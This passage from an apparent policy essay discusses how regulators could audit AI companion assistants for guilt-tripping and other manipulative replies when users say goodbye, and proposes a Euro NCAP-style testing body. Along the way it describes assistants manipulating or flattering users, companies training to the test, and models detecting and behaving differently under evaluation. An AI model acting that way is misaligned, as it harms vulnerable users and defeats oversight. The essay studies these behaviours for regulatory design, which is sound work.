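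The rate also depends on the mix of personas. Suppose half of them are lonely and account for 30 of the 37 bad replies. Lonely personas then get bad replies to 15% of their goodbyes, and the others to 3.5%. If only one real user in ten resembles the lonely personas, the rate across all users is about 4.7%, just below the limit. A company could accurately report that figure while its assistant guilt-tripped lonely users three times as often as the limit allows. The regulator should therefore set the limit for each group separately.

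### Inspecting the causes

Some laws depend on why an assistant behaves as it does, including Oregon's ban on rewards and affirmations and the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. A regulator cannot establish a company's purpose from test conversations, but might be able to from the company's records.

| What the regulator examines | What it could learn | Legal power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to test users | How often the assistant breaks the rule | Freedom to test despite the company's terms of service |
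| Training objectives | Whether training rewarded approval or longer use | Power to demand documents and question staff |
| Internal experiments | Whether the company knew that a tactic kept users longer | The same, plus a duty on the company to keep records |
| Conversation logs | How often real users meet the tactic | Access to personal data, with privacy safeguards |

The first power is the easiest to grant. Many companies already sell access to their models through an API, which lets other software send messages automatically. But a model may behave differently through the API than in the company's app, which can add its own instructions and memory. A company could also change its terms or block testers. Goutbeek proposes a law against obstructing independent safety tests of assistants that people use for emotional support.

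Training records would have helped explain why GPT-4o was sycophantic. They are less useful for predicting behaviour, because a reward for "helpfulness" looks harmless in the records even if it ends up favouring flattery.

A company's own retention experiments could provide the strongest evidence, because the results might show that it released a tactic knowing that it kept users longer. But a careful company might stop measuring the tactic or delete the results. Requiring companies to run these experiments and keep the results would prevent this, though it would cost small companies more than large ones.

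Conversation logs would show what happens to real users over months, including users unlike any of the test personas. But they also contain some of the most private things people write. To protect privacy, the company could run the regulator's scoring program on its own computers and hand over only the totals. The regulator would still need to check a sample of conversations, with names removed, to confirm that the program had run properly.

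The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from very large platforms and search engines, but chatbots may fall outside both this rule and the act's ban on manipulative design. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. Goutbeek points out that treating ChatGPT as a very large search engine would cover searches, but that most companionship takes place in ordinary conversation. AI companions also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, so their makers have only light transparency duties.

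In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compare Australia's online safety code with the AI companion laws of New York and California and with OpenAI's own rules. They consider Australia's accountability requirements very strong, but want the code to cover harmful relationships with chatbots more fully. OpenAI's rules cover unhealthy relationships in detail but provide little outside accountability.

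### Training to the test

Once a regulator publishes its test, companies can train on it. A company might train its companion to answer "I think I'll log off now" with a cheerful good night, but still beg users to stay when they type "gtg". The company would then pass the test without complying with the rule. But if the companion learned to accept every kind of goodbye, training on the test would have produced the compliance the regulator wanted.

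A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this as one reason outsiders need to see more than a finished model. Simulated users are especially easy to detect if they all write tidy sentences and leave after the fifth message.

The regulator can make cheating harder by publishing the rule and scoring guide but keeping the test messages secret and replacing them for each audit. It can also run last year's messages, since published, alongside the new ones. If an assistant breaks the rule after 1% of the old goodbyes and 9% of the new ones, the company has probably trained it on the old test. Testers should use ordinary accounts and payment methods so that the company cannot identify them.

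The audit should also count tactics that the rule doesn't yet cover. Suppose a company cuts guilt-tripping from 9% of goodbyes to 1% but increases teasers from 5% to 20%. It now complies with a rule against guilt-tripping, but its users have more trouble leaving than before.

A company cannot challenge a test that is kept secret from it. After each decision, the regulator should therefore give the company the conversations behind the decision and stop using the test messages in them. If the company disputed the result, an independent laboratory could repeat the test with new messages.

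### Who would run the tests?

A regulator can fine companies and demand records, which no other candidate can do. The usual obstacle is a lack of money, as it was for Belgium's gambling regulator. Basic tests of how an assistant responds when a user says goodbye are fairly cheap, and several countries could share a laboratory. Month-long tests in many languages would cost more, as would the court cases that follow.

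App stores could require companion apps to pass a test before listing them, and remove any that fail. But the stores' record with loot boxes is discouraging, and they earn a share of the purchases that longer conversations may produce. Google would also be judging rivals of its own assistant. Neither Google nor Apple controls the chatbots on ordinary websites.

Academic researchers have produced most of the existing evidence, and publicity about Xiao's audit led some game companies to change their products. But researchers cannot compel companies to answer them. In Europe, Goutbeek explains, a clinical study of psychiatric patients using a chatbot would also have to treat the chatbot as a medical device, which requires registration and approval, even though the same patients can use it freely at home.

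His main proposal is a testing body modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars and published star ratings since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, and relies on buyers, insurers and company fleet managers to heed its ratings. When the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and its maker withdrew it. Some manufacturers that had resisted the programme later paid for tests of their own cars.

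Research cited by Goutbeek found that the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Some of this difference may come from who drives the cars and where, but it suggests that the ratings reflect real-world safety. By its own estimate, Euro NCAP helped save 78,000 lives in its first 20 years.

The equivalent body for assistants would test them for sycophancy, emotional manipulation and poor responses to a crisis. Parents could compare products, and authorities could use the results to start investigations. Goutbeek suggests three possible hosts:

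- the EU's AI Office, which has technical staff but is short of resources and has a supervisory role;
- an independent non-profit organisation backed by governments, consumer groups and health bodies;
- a few EU countries that start testing before any formal body exists.

The last could begin soonest. Euro NCAP itself grew out of tests that Britain's transport department ran in its existing research laboratory.

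Ratings may influence the market for assistants less than the market for cars. Almost all car buyers want to avoid injury, whereas participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the assistant that took their side. A poor rating for flattery might even attract some customers. Schools and employers that choose assistants for other people have more reason to care about flattery, and could use the ratings as fleet managers use safety ratings for cars.

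Unlike a car, an assistant may also change the week after its test, so each rating would need a date and a version number, and should expire after a few months. The body would also have no equivalent of crash records to check whether its scores predict what happens to users. At first it should publish separate results for each behaviour rather than a single star rating, because no one knows enough about overall safety to justify one.

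### Do the outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI check user wellbeing?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors examine their models and safety work. These assessors could in principle inspect training and retention experiments, but their announced work mostly concerns other dangers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as current evaluators, and mentions early discussions with several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has access similar to an employee's, and its November report examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Accenture's work includes looking for faults in models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend.

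OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI's earlier outside tests had a similar emphasis. According to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, tests of GPT-5 covered topics such as deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

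Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, comes closest to assessing user wellbeing. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says it will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Manipulation could include pleading with a user to stay, but the announcement does not mention flattery, companionship or retention. Transluce also works on child safety, so it would be well placed to extend the assessment to these topics if OpenAI agreed.

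OpenAI decides whether to give Transluce any further access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report. Transluce may say publicly what it was refused and whether the removals affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but this would matter little for a study of users, who talk to released models. AI safety researchers told NPR (2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*) that the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

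Even much closer access has limits when it is voluntary. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the ground that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been removed. A company could give the same reason for withholding an experiment on what keeps users talking, so a regulator that needed the experiment to prove a violation would need the power to demand it.
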